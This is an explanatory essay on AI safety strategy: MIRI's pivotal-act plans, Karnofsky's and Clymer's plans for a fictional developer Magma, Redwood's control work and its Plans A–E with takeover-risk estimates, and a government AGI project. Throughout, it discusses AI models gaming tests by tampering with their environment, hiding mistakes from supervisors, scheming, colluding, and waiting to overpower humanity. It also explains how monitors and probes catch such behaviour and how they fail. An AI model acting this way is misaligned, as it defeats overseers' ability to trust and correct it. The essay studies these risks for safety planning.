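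Taylor brought up task-directed AGI and pivotal acts, and wrote that MIRI was at the very least advising others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world. She recalled private discussions at MIRI of acts such as melting all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. She did not know how much power MIRI thought it had to bring any of this about, and said MIRI's confidentiality complicated the question.

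Habryka replied that he wanted people to publish advice for anyone who ends up building superintelligence. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from saying what someone should do with such a system if they were going to build it anyway and had as much legitimacy as possible. He said that MIRI now hoped to bring about a pivotal act, an international ban on AI, and that nobody would call this a takeover.

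Taylor and Habryka disagreed less than their tone suggested. Taylor had not claimed to know that MIRI wanted to take over the world. Habryka could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system, but he thought it unlikely and objected to people treating it as common knowledge.

They still disagreed about how much power a pivotal act involves, and Taylor's argument was stronger. Habryka said none of Arbital's examples sounded like taking over the world. But preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences means controlling what every other AGI project does, and Yudkowsky's checklist gave the operators an effective veto over the long-run future. Taylor quoted Arbital's warning about the temptation to users as an admission that power would be concentrated. She added that MIRI's researchers had expected a lead so large that even a deliberately inefficient AGI would be enough.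 A ban negotiated by governments distributes power quite differently and is much closer to what Critch wanted. Habryka's use of "pivotal act" for both kinds of action hides Critch's distinction.

Dai then explained that he had mostly meant the debate about a sovereign AI more than twelve years earlier. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky, who had the most influence there, was also the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. Nobody in the thread replied on MIRI's behalf.

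### What the record supports

Commenters found much written evidence. Dai also posted a history of MIRI's strategy generated with an AI search tool. Its interpretations are less reliable than the documents it quotes, including MIRI's bylaws and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with a large grant-maker. Together these documents show that who was expected to build AGI changed over time.

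| Date | Document | Who would build the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Founding mission of the Singularity Institute, MIRI's original name | The institute |
| Online in 2011 | Video of Yudkowsky: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us" | The institute |
| Early 2013 | Revised bylaws, under which MIRI would build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary" | MIRI, if it had to |
| October 2013 | Conversation with Open Philanthropy | MIRI, or another project with enough concern for safety |
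| 2017 | Strategy summary | An unnamed project that meets MIRI's standard |
| 2022 | Staff member's comment | Groups already at the frontier |

The conversation of October 2013 is the most informative. Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he saw little hope in approaching some AGI project thirty years later with a pile of research results. The reason given was that the quickest way to AGI is probably a jumble of machine learning and narrower algorithms, whereas engineers who want guarantees about a system's behaviour have to design it differently from the start. If so, advice would come too late for a developer who had already chosen the quick way. In 2013, then, Yudkowsky expected to build the system or be close to the people who did, rather than have MIRI publish plans for strangers.

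Some of that closeness survived in the later texts. The 2017 checklist was for any project, but a new project essentially had to trust Yudkowsky or Soares. MIRI's aim had also changed by then. Eli Tyre, another commenter, thought MIRI had deliberately switched from aiming for a sovereign AI to aiming for a minimal one in about 2016, though he was unsure of the date. Dai's AI-generated history put the change a year or two earlier, because Yudkowsky created the Arbital page on task-directed AGI in June 2015.

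The record after that is hard to interpret because of secrecy. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to release it. Yudkowsky also withheld the pivotal act he had in mind. He has written that melting all GPUs was a stand-in with about the right power and degree of political unacceptability, and that the real proposal would be easier to align. The substitution let him tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it. Dai, who indicated that he knew what the real act was, thought it had similar problems to the stand-in, which would fail because people would start making new GPUs the next day. Others cannot check this or criticise the plan, because its main step is secret.

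Dai's corrected claim is therefore well supported: until about 2013 MIRI, or at least its most influential member, intended that MIRI or a group very like it would build a world-altering AI. His original wording fairly described the power the AI would have had, but made the plan sound like an attempt to rule, when its stated purpose was to carry out humanity's considered wishes. The public texts from 2017 onward support Habryka, since they describe what an adequate project should do and never say that MIRI will be that project. The public texts cannot settle what MIRI intended during the confidential years.

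One LessWrong commenter complained that, as far as they knew, MIRI had never said publicly that it once planned to switch on such an AI by itself and now considered this a mistake. With a sentence to that effect at the top of the Arbital articles, readers would have known which of MIRI's writings to take as advice.

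## Two plans for an imaginary developer called Magma

Arbital's articles on pivotal acts never named the operator of the AGI, and in 2025 readers were still arguing about whether MIRI had meant itself. Two writers at other organisations that do not build AGI addressed their advice to an imaginary company instead. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky advised Magma, a leading AI developer about a year from building transformative AI, meaning AI that could automate much of science and technology. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had invented Magma for an analysis of how AI systems might seize control. Josh Clymer gave Magma a different plan in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), published on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned.

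### Karnofsky's assumptions

Karnofsky called his method nearcasting. A nearcaster asks what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. He made four main assumptions:

- Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year.
- It would train the system with human feedback on diverse tasks, which means rewarding behaviour that people approve of across a wide range of jobs.
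- It can spend between six months and two years on extra safety measures before anyone else is likely to deploy a similar system.
- Researchers still can't see much of what happens inside an AI model, and AI has not yet transformed the economy.

Karnofsky also adopted Cotra's conclusion that the easiest way to train such a system would produce one that tries to overpower humanity. If Magma punished the bad behaviour it saw, the system might learn to behave well until it could succeed. He did not claim to be confident of this, but wanted to know what Magma should do if it were true.

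He admitted that his assumptions imply a faster change than he really expected. But a sudden change is easier to picture, and if AI does arrive soon, people will have little time to think then. He also hoped that people would repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how the answers changed.

### Magma's dilemma

Magma can cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system. Karnofsky called this action risk. If Magma's leaders decide not to build anything so dangerous, a less careful company may build it instead, which he called inaction risk. Magma therefore aims to stop less cautious developers from causing a catastrophe without causing one itself.

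Magma could deploy safe and powerful AI widely to find and fix security holes before a misaligned system exploited them. It could also use the AI for alignment research and share the results with competitors, which would reduce both risks. The AI could help Magma check that companies and governments were keeping to an agreement, or suggest better ways to handle the situation. Magma could also use it to help a government or an international body enforce rules against dangerous AI, possibly by military means.

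The enforcement option comes close to a pivotal act. Karnofsky said it raised many concerns, and he wanted Magma to work with a suitable government, ideally under existing regulations. He preferred not to frame the problem around pivotal acts, because he thought things could go well without any single decisive act.

### The measures in order

Magma first has to decide what kind of system it wants. Karnofsky hoped for value-alignment, where the system pursues what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing. He thought three other properties might be easier to train. An honest system doesn't give deceptive answers to fairly simple questions, a corrigible one lets people change it or shut it down, and a legible one helps people follow its reasoning. If Magma requests a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as any on the market, an illegible system might supply factory instructions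 and point out that its instructions have always worked, while a legible one would teach the engineers enough to build the panel themselves. Nobody knew how to train any of these properties reliably, so he advised Magma to try for all of them.

The first of his four main measures is accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding only behaviour that is actually good. A model that writes software might tamper with its testing environment to make its code seem to work better than it does. If the supervisors don't notice the tampering and reward the model, they teach it to look for other tricks they won't notice. Magma can reduce such mistakes by splitting a job into pieces small enough to check, or by having a second AI argue against the first.

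Next, Magma has to make the model's good behaviour last in situations unlike training. The most important of these is a real opportunity to take power, which Magma can't safely stage. Magma can search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it, a technique called adversarial training. Karnofsky was very unsure how much this would help. A capable model might work out that it had only been penalised in tests, and that it could get away with more once deployed.

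The third measure is to deny a misaligned system opportunities to do damage, through strong computer security, supervisors who are hard to manipulate, and limits on how much AI systems do on their own. The fourth is to keep testing whether the other three are working. If an audit uncovers deception, Karnofsky wanted Magma to conclude that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than just correct the model and move on.

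Several tools would help with all four measures. Magma could learn to read a model's internal state, or use systems too limited to be very dangerous. Karnofsky most emphasised AI checks and balances, in which AI systems with different abilities and incentives examine each other's work. This could fail if people can't tell which of two disagreeing systems is right, or if the systems collude. He thought the main open questions included whether checks and balances would work, how cautious the developers would be, and whether AI would suddenly become far more capable than its supervisors.

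He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%, but he did not give a specific probability of success.

### Clymer's three endings

Clymer focused less on training techniques than on how a responsible developer should divide its effort as AI improves. He presented his plan as an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation to AI companies. It covers what Magma should do until it reaches one of three outcomes.

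In the first outcome, safe AI makes Magma's human researchers obsolete, and people can hand both development and safety work over to Magma's AI systems. Magma then doesn't have to work out for itself how to align a superintelligence, but it does have to build AI systems it can trust with the problem. In the second, the leading developers agree to a long pause. In the third, which Clymer called self-destruction, Magma deliberately lets its competitors overtake it and stops being a leading developer.

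The main trigger for changing course is AI meaningfully speeding up Magma's own software research. Before that point, Clymer wanted Magma to scale up its models aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which meant raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and preparing extreme security.

These preparations suit different endings. Magma can't hand over to AI researchers unless it knows how to get trustworthy safety research out of them. A coordinated pause is more likely if governments and other companies already understand the danger. Security matters for both, since a thief with Magma's models could continue developing them while Magma paused or checked its work. Self-destruction needs leaders who are willing to give up the company's position, which is harder to prepare. Arnold's doubt about whether staff would stop when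 a model looked too dangerous applies even more strongly here.

"Scale aggressively" is surprising advice from a safety nonprofit. The argument is that a developer far behind the frontier would have neither the AI labour to do the safety research nor much influence over its competitors. But the advice depends on Magma noticing when the trigger has been met and acting on it. The word "meaningfully" leaves plenty of room for judgement, and a company making money from larger models will be tempted to decide that it hasn't been met.

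### One decision under both plans

Suppose Magma has a new model that does much of its researchers' programming. The company must decide whether to train a successor with ten times the computing power. During testing, auditors find that the current model sometimes hides its mistakes from its supervisors.

On Karnofsky's advice, Magma would not train the successor yet. He wanted it to move in small steps and avoid building a poorly understood system vastly more powerful than the ones it already trusted. Magma would treat the hidden mistakes as evidence that its training methods were failing, try to fix them, and show the evidence to other developers. It could do this for six months to two years. After that, each month of delay would make it more likely that someone less careful would build such a powerful system first. Karnofsky gave no rule for deciding when this danger outweighs the danger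 of going ahead.

Clymer's Magma would first ask how much the model had sped up its research. If the speed-up was small, Magma would by default train the successor and use the auditors' discovery to raise awareness. If the speed-up was meaningful, scaling would no longer be the default. Magma would direct its AI labour towards safety and work towards a handover, and the evidence of deception might help persuade other developers to pause. If neither a handover nor a pause looked achievable, Magma could let other developers overtake it.

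The two plans can lead Magma to opposite decisions on the same evidence. In Karnofsky's plan, Magma reacts to signs of misalignment whenever they appear, whereas in Clymer's it reacts mainly to how useful AI has become for research. An advantage of Clymer's plan is that it covers what Magma should do if it runs out of good options. Karnofsky's is safer if a model can become dangerous before it speeds up research much.

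### A plan or a playbook

In 2023 Karnofsky explained why he preferred the word "playbook" to "plan" when discussing AI risk. To him, "plan" suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. Starting a company requires a plan, for example, because doing nothing will definitely not produce one. He thought AI risk was different because humanity had a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field of AI safety grew no further, though he did not think that chance was nearly good enough.

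A playbook is a set of actions, each of which might help whether or not the others succeed. Karnofsky's had four: alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI companies, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Most of these would help a little even with limited success, and more with greater success. People could try several and do more of what worked, and most people could choose between them based on what they were good at.

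Karnofsky acknowledged that people who think catastrophe is nearly certain will want something more like a plan than a playbook. The choice also depends on who needs the advice. A playbook suits a philanthropist with many grants to make or a graduate choosing a career, but a company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and needs to know what to put first.

By this standard, his own advice to Magma is mostly a playbook, with many measures that might each help and few rules about when to stop. Clymer's is closer to a plan because it has an order, a trigger and three endings. That makes it easier to criticise. Someone can argue that the trigger comes too late, but it is hard to show that a playbook is wrong when its writer expects some of the measures to fail.

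### What the critics said

The most detailed response to Karnofsky was *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, by two writers who appear in it as Eli and Charlotte. They liked the exercise but warned that people would take such stories too seriously. They wrote that they would regret it if readers mistook their document for a promising plan.

They suggested an alternative in which Magma agrees with other leading developers to deploy whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it. Even the most careful company may be unlucky. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of building a well-aligned system and a rival has a 4% chance. Magma will probably fail, and if its tests are any good, they will probably show this. After testing, Magma would put its own chance below 4% more than half the time, and would then prefer to let the rival try. In a separate toy model, a company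 that had put a third more resources into alignment than another still had a 30% chance of preferring the other's system after testing its own. They thought Karnofsky probably wouldn't disagree with this.

They did disagree with his claim that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce its appeal to an AI system. For example, suppose approval is worth 1 point to the system. If supervisors catch half of all deception, a penalty of just over 1 point makes deception lose points on average. If they catch only 5%, the penalty has to be more than 19 points, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. But if supervisors also wrongly punish honest work 5% of the time, a penalty of 19 points cancels the average gain from honest work, and the system may as well do nothing. Magma would therefore need to know how often it catches deception and very rarely punish honest work.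 Even then, the system may not care about reward in the way the calculation assumes.

Eli and Charlotte were also more pessimistic about people judging debates between AI systems, since debates between humans don't reliably favour the truth. They questioned Magma's window of six months to two years. Developers may have longer than two years if they can cooperate, or less than six months if they compete and spy on each other, so a time in between might be unlikely. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's plan, because most of his measures need that window.

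Eli gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and Charlotte gave it 56%. They then estimated how much worse things would be if half the talent working on AI risk disappeared. Eli thought this would reduce the chance of survival by about 3% of its value, from 25% to a little over 24%. Charlotte thought it would reduce it by about 0.4%, which would hardly change the 56%. Eli's reason was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. If they are right, even a very good plan can't improve the odds much. They called these estimates very rough.

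Comments on the EA Forum were friendlier. A member who selected the post for special attention said it had significantly improved her picture of how people might build AI safely. Another reader thought Karnofsky was describing ordinary software testing in unusual language, and found the doomsday scenarios speculative. No commenter there took the post to mean that Open Philanthropy intended to build AI. Karnofsky replied only once in that thread, six months later, to say he had fixed a broken link.

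In exchanges collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that people could judge safety research done by AI, and suggested that Karnofsky use his experience with grantees as a guide to how hard it is to evaluate anyone's work. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy could hire security experts and tell whether they were improving its security. He also argued that if today's alignment researchers would succeed given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability. Both Magma plans rely heavily on this claim. His security example supports the claim only in part, because checking for a known kind of weakness is much easier than judging a new theory of alignment.

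Steven Byrnes pressed Karnofsky on whether Magma could make AI safer by rewarding sensible steps instead of results. Byrnes imagined an AI that breaks into a website to read a textbook, then uses what it learned to suggest an excellent first step. The supervisor sees only the suggestion and rewards it. Karnofsky answered that Magma could restrict what the AI does while it comes up with suggestions. He claimed only that this kind of training avoids actively rewarding bad behaviour, and accepted that an AI might still develop dangerous aims in other ways.

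### Who is supposed to be Magma?

Karnofsky wrote that he focused on one fictional company purely for convenience, and that he would say largely the same about other AI companies. Using a fictional company has other advantages for a writer outside the industry. Some of Yudkowsky's verdicts on real companies and people were bound to become dated or cause offence. A plan for Magma can avoid such verdicts, and no company can complain that the writer has misunderstood how it works. The writer can also say exactly what Magma should do without implying that any real company has agreed to it, or that the writer's own organisation plans to do it.

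But Magma is imaginary, so both writers could choose its circumstances. Karnofsky gave it a lead and time to spare, and both gave it leaders who care about the risk. They could then set aside investors who want a return and employees who leave for a competitor. A real developer facing those pressures might agree with all the advice and still be unable to follow it.

The Magma plans also don't specify which real company should act. Leaders of several companies may each believe that their own is careful and its competitors are reckless. Each can then cite inaction risk as a reason to keep building, and together they produce the race they all fear. Neither plan includes a test, like Yudkowsky's six dimensions, for whether a company deserves to see itself as Magma. Eli and Charlotte's agreement would help, because a company that signed it would have to compare its system with everyone else's.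 Eli and Charlotte also asked how the advice would change if Magma were a government.

### Where the two writers worked

Clymer wrote about Magma while at Redwood, which has also published plans for different levels of political will. He had been a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had then worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where he studied how AI could cause catastrophic harm. METR's staff page *Josh Clymer* now lists him as a former employee. *Joshua Clymer*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a researcher at Redwood. The profile describes his ultimate goal as turning safety, as far as possible, into a number that AI agents can work to improve, which fits a plan in which AI takes over the safety research.

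Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote about Magma, but he already had close ties to AI developers and later went to work for one. He had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's co-founder and president. He disclosed her position, and her shares in both companies, when he included a careful AI company in his playbook. He then became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he wrote about the principles behind companies' voluntary safety commitments. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. A spokesperson told them he was working on its responsible scaling policy and on planning for highly advanced AI.

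None of this shows that Karnofsky wrote the 2022 post for Anthropic, which he joined more than two years later. But the dilemma he had described for Magma soon became part of his job. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits Karnofsky with leading its development. Anthropic's main justification for the change was an inaction risk: if it slowed down to add safety measures while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the change to upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

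## Redwood's plans for different levels of political will

Karnofsky allowed Magma between six months and two years for extra safety work. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), written in a personal capacity that January, he imagined a developer that would accept no more than three months' delay. It tells him that it fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan. Hobbhahn wanted to be able to give this developer the best possible plan, and he did not think anyone had published a good enough one.

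Political will here means how much cost and delay companies and governments will accept to reduce AI risk. Hobbhahn assumed there would be little of it and asked what a developer could still do. Redwood published Clymer's plan for Magma the same month, and its researchers later asked what people should do at several levels of political will.

### An answer for the impatient developer

Hobbhahn considered Karnofsky's advice to Magma and a checklist by the AI researcher Sam Bowman insufficient for the stakes, though he didn't think either writer had intended a full plan. He said companies' safety frameworks were a step in the right direction but lacked detail. He wanted AGI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them.

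He also hoped a funder would pay for a prize for the best short-timeline plan, with a panel of expert judges. In July 2025, a post titled "Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans" appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum and linked to his post.

His median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. He thought people who expected slower progress should still give this more than a 10% chance, which was enough to justify having a plan.

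Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The first is that nobody can steal the developer's models, which a thief could run without the safeguards, and that the models can't copy themselves out. For this he asked for at least the fourth of the five security levels in a report by the think tank RAND. The second is that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its overseers. If it is, the developer is relying for its safety research on an AI that is working against it. If the developer achieves both goals, it can use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and so make the next system safer.

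The plan relies on improved versions of existing tools. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and Hobbhahn wanted developers to preserve this. He suggested accepting double the running cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, if this made the reasoning easier to understand. Other AI models could then check the reasoning and actions for signs of scheming, and simple detectors called probes could check a model's internal state for the same signs. A company could run thousands of probes at once for almost nothing, but Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work.

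If the model's reasoning stops being readable, or no longer reflects why the model acts, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on control, an approach developed at Redwood. Developers assume that the model is scheming and look for ways to get useful work from it without giving it a chance to do serious harm. One team designs the safeguards, and another tests them by playing the part of the scheming model. Hobbhahn wanted AI companies to do about a hundred times as much work on control as Redwood had done, using their most advanced systems.

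He considered all this essential, along with better tests and a much deeper understanding of scheming. For example, someone with access to real usage data could examine 100 million responses to see how often models scheme. He gave a lower priority to better alignment training, fundamental research, openness about safety reasoning and a safety-first culture. He thought the right culture probably existed only in militaries, if anywhere, and that no company could build it in time. He thought companies should at least get their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause.

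Hobbhahn admitted that the plan was inconsistent. He assumed little political will when he chose the delay, but more when he chose the measures. A company that won't wait more than three months may also refuse to double its running costs. His default scenario also assumes that the US government protects the project and that the company keeps its best model from the public.

### What his readers thought was missing

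A commenter named Akash pointed out that the plan assumed governments would not react in time. Akash thought this was plausible, but that the assumption excluded any work that might make them react. A government-focused plan would include demonstrations of dangerous AI, briefings for senior officials, and proposals ready for when governments became worried. Akash argued that nobody should be confident that the US government would stay out, since Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write a government-focused plan.

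Another commenter objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any essential measure would very likely lead to catastrophe. The commenter thought reading a model's reasoning would probably be enough to stop the first AI useful as a researcher from scheming successfully, even without control as a second defence. Hobbhahn conceded that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out a measure would exceed the risk he was willing to take.

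One reader was about 80% confident that better algorithms would soon let almost anyone train dangerous AI. Employees can leak algorithms far more easily than they can steal a model. Someone replied that planners should mostly ignore that scenario because governance would be nearly useless in it, but the reader didn't want to give up on a scenario they considered about 80% likely. The two disagreed about whether to prepare for the most likely future or the one where preparation helps most.

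A commenter also pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, had written a detailed plan in 2023, though it was rough, out of date and hard for outsiders to follow. Greenblatt, Clymer and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, had commented on Hobbhahn's draft.

### Ten people inside a company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers an AI company that is rushing and mostly ignores the danger of misalignment, but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They have little money or influence. Anything they do has to cost little, use little computing power and cause their colleagues hardly any trouble, or the company may reverse it. They can gather evidence of risk, put some safeguards in place and do alignment research.

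*Ten people on the inside* calls the other extreme the "safety case" regime, in which AI poses minimal risk if every developer follows the required approach. Shlegeris thought developers probably wouldn't hold themselves to this standard, because it would put them at too great a competitive disadvantage, but he agreed that it was a useful hypothetical. He developed many of these ideas in conversation with Greenblatt.

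The ten insiders could carry out only some of the measures Hobbhahn considers essential. They could probably install probes, which cost almost nothing to run, but they couldn't make the company double its running costs to keep a model's reasoning readable, or protect its models from a foreign intelligence agency. A list of good measures therefore isn't much use to them unless it shows which ones their managers would accept.

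### From Plan A to Plan E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) extended this idea from companies to governments. It described four plans, each requiring less political will than the one before, and a fifth case, E, with almost no effort. Greenblatt uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. A "handoff" is much like the handover to AI systems in Clymer's first ending.

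| Plan | Political will | Who acts | Delay available | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | Governments, together | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | Strong support from the US government | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Use the lead it has secured for a focused safety effort |
| C | A leading company will spend its lead on safety | That company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand off quickly and perhaps untidily |
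| D | Very little support within the company | A small team inside it | Less than under C | Get safety research out of AI with limited computing power, and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | Hardly anyone | Practically none | Try to increase political will |

Each of these is a contingency plan for a particular level of political will, so Greenblatt could describe what a small team should do under Plan D without recommending that a company give safety only a small team.

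Suppose Magma's auditors find that a new model hides its mistakes. Under Plan A, governments could hold back more capable models for years while researchers work out why. Under Plan C, Magma's leaders could use some of their few months' lead to work on the problem, but a competitor would catch up if they took too long. Under Plan D, the safety team couldn't stop Magma from training the next model, but it could monitor the current model more closely, show colleagues the evidence and try to get honest research from the model anyway. Under Plan E, there might be nobody at Magma to do this, so people outside the company would have to persuade others to care about the problem.

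The developer Hobbhahn describes falls between Plans C and D. It will accept a three-month delay and says it will follow advice, which sounds like Plan C. But if it refuses every measure that raises its costs, its safety staff will be working in conditions closer to Plan D.

### Adding up the risk

Greenblatt also estimated takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems seize control from people. His estimates were 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E.

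The overall risk is the sum, across all the plans, of the risk under each plan multiplied by the probability that the world ends up with it. As a simplified example that leaves out Plans B and C, if Plan A has a 10% chance, Plan D 60% and Plan E 30%, the overall risk is 0.10 × 7% + 0.60 × 45% + 0.30 × 75% = 50.2%. These three probabilities are invented for the example and are not Greenblatt's. Plan A contributes less than one percentage point of the total, and the rest comes from Plans D and E, in which companies make little or no effort.

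Now suppose that campaigners persuade some company leaders to take safety more seriously, and ten percentage points of probability move from Plan D to Plan C. The other plans' probabilities don't change, so whatever they are, the total risk falls by 0.10 × (45% − the risk under Plan C). The risk under Plan C should lie between the 7% under Plan A and the 45% under Plan D, so the fall is at most 0.10 × (45% − 7%), or 3.8 percentage points. If Plan C's risk were halfway between them, at 26%, the total in the example would fall by 1.9 points, from 50.2% to 48.3%.

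Moving ten points from E to D would reduce the total by 0.10 × (75% − 45%), or 3 points, and moving ten from D to A would reduce it by 3.8. On these figures, getting a small safety team into a company that would otherwise do almost nothing is worth nearly as much as replacing the small team's efforts with an international agreement, and is presumably far easier.

All of this rests on Greenblatt's judgement alone. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Greenblatt had come second out of 413 entries in forecasting AI progress in 2025. This is a good reason to listen to him about how quickly AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust his takeover estimates, because nobody has been able to score a forecast of that kind. By July 2026 he was estimating a takeover risk of about 19% under a newer version of Plan A. The calculation is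 more useful for showing which disagreements matter. For example, someone who thinks a small team achieves almost nothing would estimate similar risks under D and E, and so would see little benefit in moving from E to D.

### Why prepare for the worse cases?

Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better. He considered the staff and leaders of AI companies particularly important.

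The same arithmetic helps to explain this. People can reduce the total risk by making a better plan more likely or by making a plan safer. In the simplified example, Plan D has a 60% chance of being used, so research that cut its risk from 45% to 40% would reduce the total risk by 3 points, as much as shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D. The same five-point cut under Plan A, which has only a 10% chance of being used, would reduce the total risk by half a point.

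Work done in advance also matters more when there is less time later. Under Plan A, governments would have ten years and a great deal of money, so there could still be time to develop a new technique. The small team under Plan D may only be able to use techniques that already exist. A way to catch a scheming model with few resources would still work if political will turned out to be high, but a ten-year research programme would not help a company that will wait only three months.

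But a measure that takes few enough resources for Plan D may not be good enough, no matter how many people refine it. If alignment turns out to need years of fundamental research, improving Plan D could use up effort without reducing the risk much. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on Plans C and D being fairly likely and possible to improve. People who think alignment is extremely hard will doubt that these plans can be improved enough.

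### Does planning for low political will help to bring it about?

People who lobby governments on AI risk have complained that Greenblatt's plans treat political will as a fixed condition, when campaigners can change it. A more serious worry is that if a respected safety organisation publishes a plan for ten employees with little computing power, a company might conclude that ten employees are enough. Officials might also feel less need to act if they hear that specialists have a fallback.

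Some of this is unfair to Greenblatt. His advice for Plan E is to increase political will, and he estimates that Plan D has nearly an even chance of ending in a takeover, which a company could hardly quote as approval. He also supports the most ambitious option. He co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends an international deal also called Plan A. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Greenblatt wrote that this plan "isn't likely to happen" but seemed worth pushing for. He added that it was reasonably robust to being carried out only in part, so a campaign that fell short could still do some good.

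But this doesn't fully answer the worry, because people who have read the estimates are not the ones most likely to misuse the plans. An executive who hears only that Redwood has a "Plan D" may assume that all the plans are acceptable and choose the least demanding. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, or whether it outweighs the help that Plan D gives to safety staff who already work in the conditions it describes. Those staff need advice now. Withholding it in the hope of making their employers more responsible would be a gamble, and would mainly hurt the people trying to reduce the risk. Redwood can reduce the danger of misuse by putting the risk estimate next to the letter whenever it describes a plan.

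Plans can also fail for reasons other than a lack of political will. A company might have all the support it needs and still find that its main alignment method doesn't work, or that AI improves much faster than it expected. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for several plans that together cover the ways the others could fail. It proposes that companies publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require plans for a set list of scenarios, including different speeds of takeoff.

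## Safety advice for a government AGI project

Greenblatt's Plan B relies on the US government to secure a lead and use it for safety work. The government could do this by running the AGI project itself, and two proposals in 2024 made this look possible. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that Washington would then even consider nationalising the research. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported.

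Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying a possible US government AGI project and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They expected the government to recognise the need for one suddenly and then wish it had had more time to work out how to run it. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), leaned towards a project because they thought the right kind could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. But they found that nobody was ready to protect one. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a large data centre, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

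### A report that takes no side

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) as a member of the Pivotal Fellowship, a research programme, and drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. This goes further than the Commission's proposal. According to the text quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), that proposal would have given contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

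Hastings-Woodhouse writes that her report "does not take a position on the likelihood or merit of centralization" and considers only how to reduce the harm if it happens. She thinks the United States should prioritise stopping autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, and that a careless government project could damage national security more than leaving AGI to companies would. She also sees an advantage in a single project, since it could set one standard for when to pause without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Her report excludes the general danger of concentrating so much power in one project, although this is one of the main reasons to oppose centralisation.

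Hastings-Woodhouse mentions four priorities in her summary but lists only three. First, she says the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is. For example, if deception gets harder to remove as models grow, that is evidence that alignment is hard, and the project may be able to stop before a catastrophe. Second, it should keep the option of giving up the race. Third, its leaders should plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. They would need a way to use their advantage without violence, while leaving rival countries their sovereignty and not provoking an attack. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case she wants the project to turn to diplomacy.

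The seven safety features are meant to make these priorities practical.

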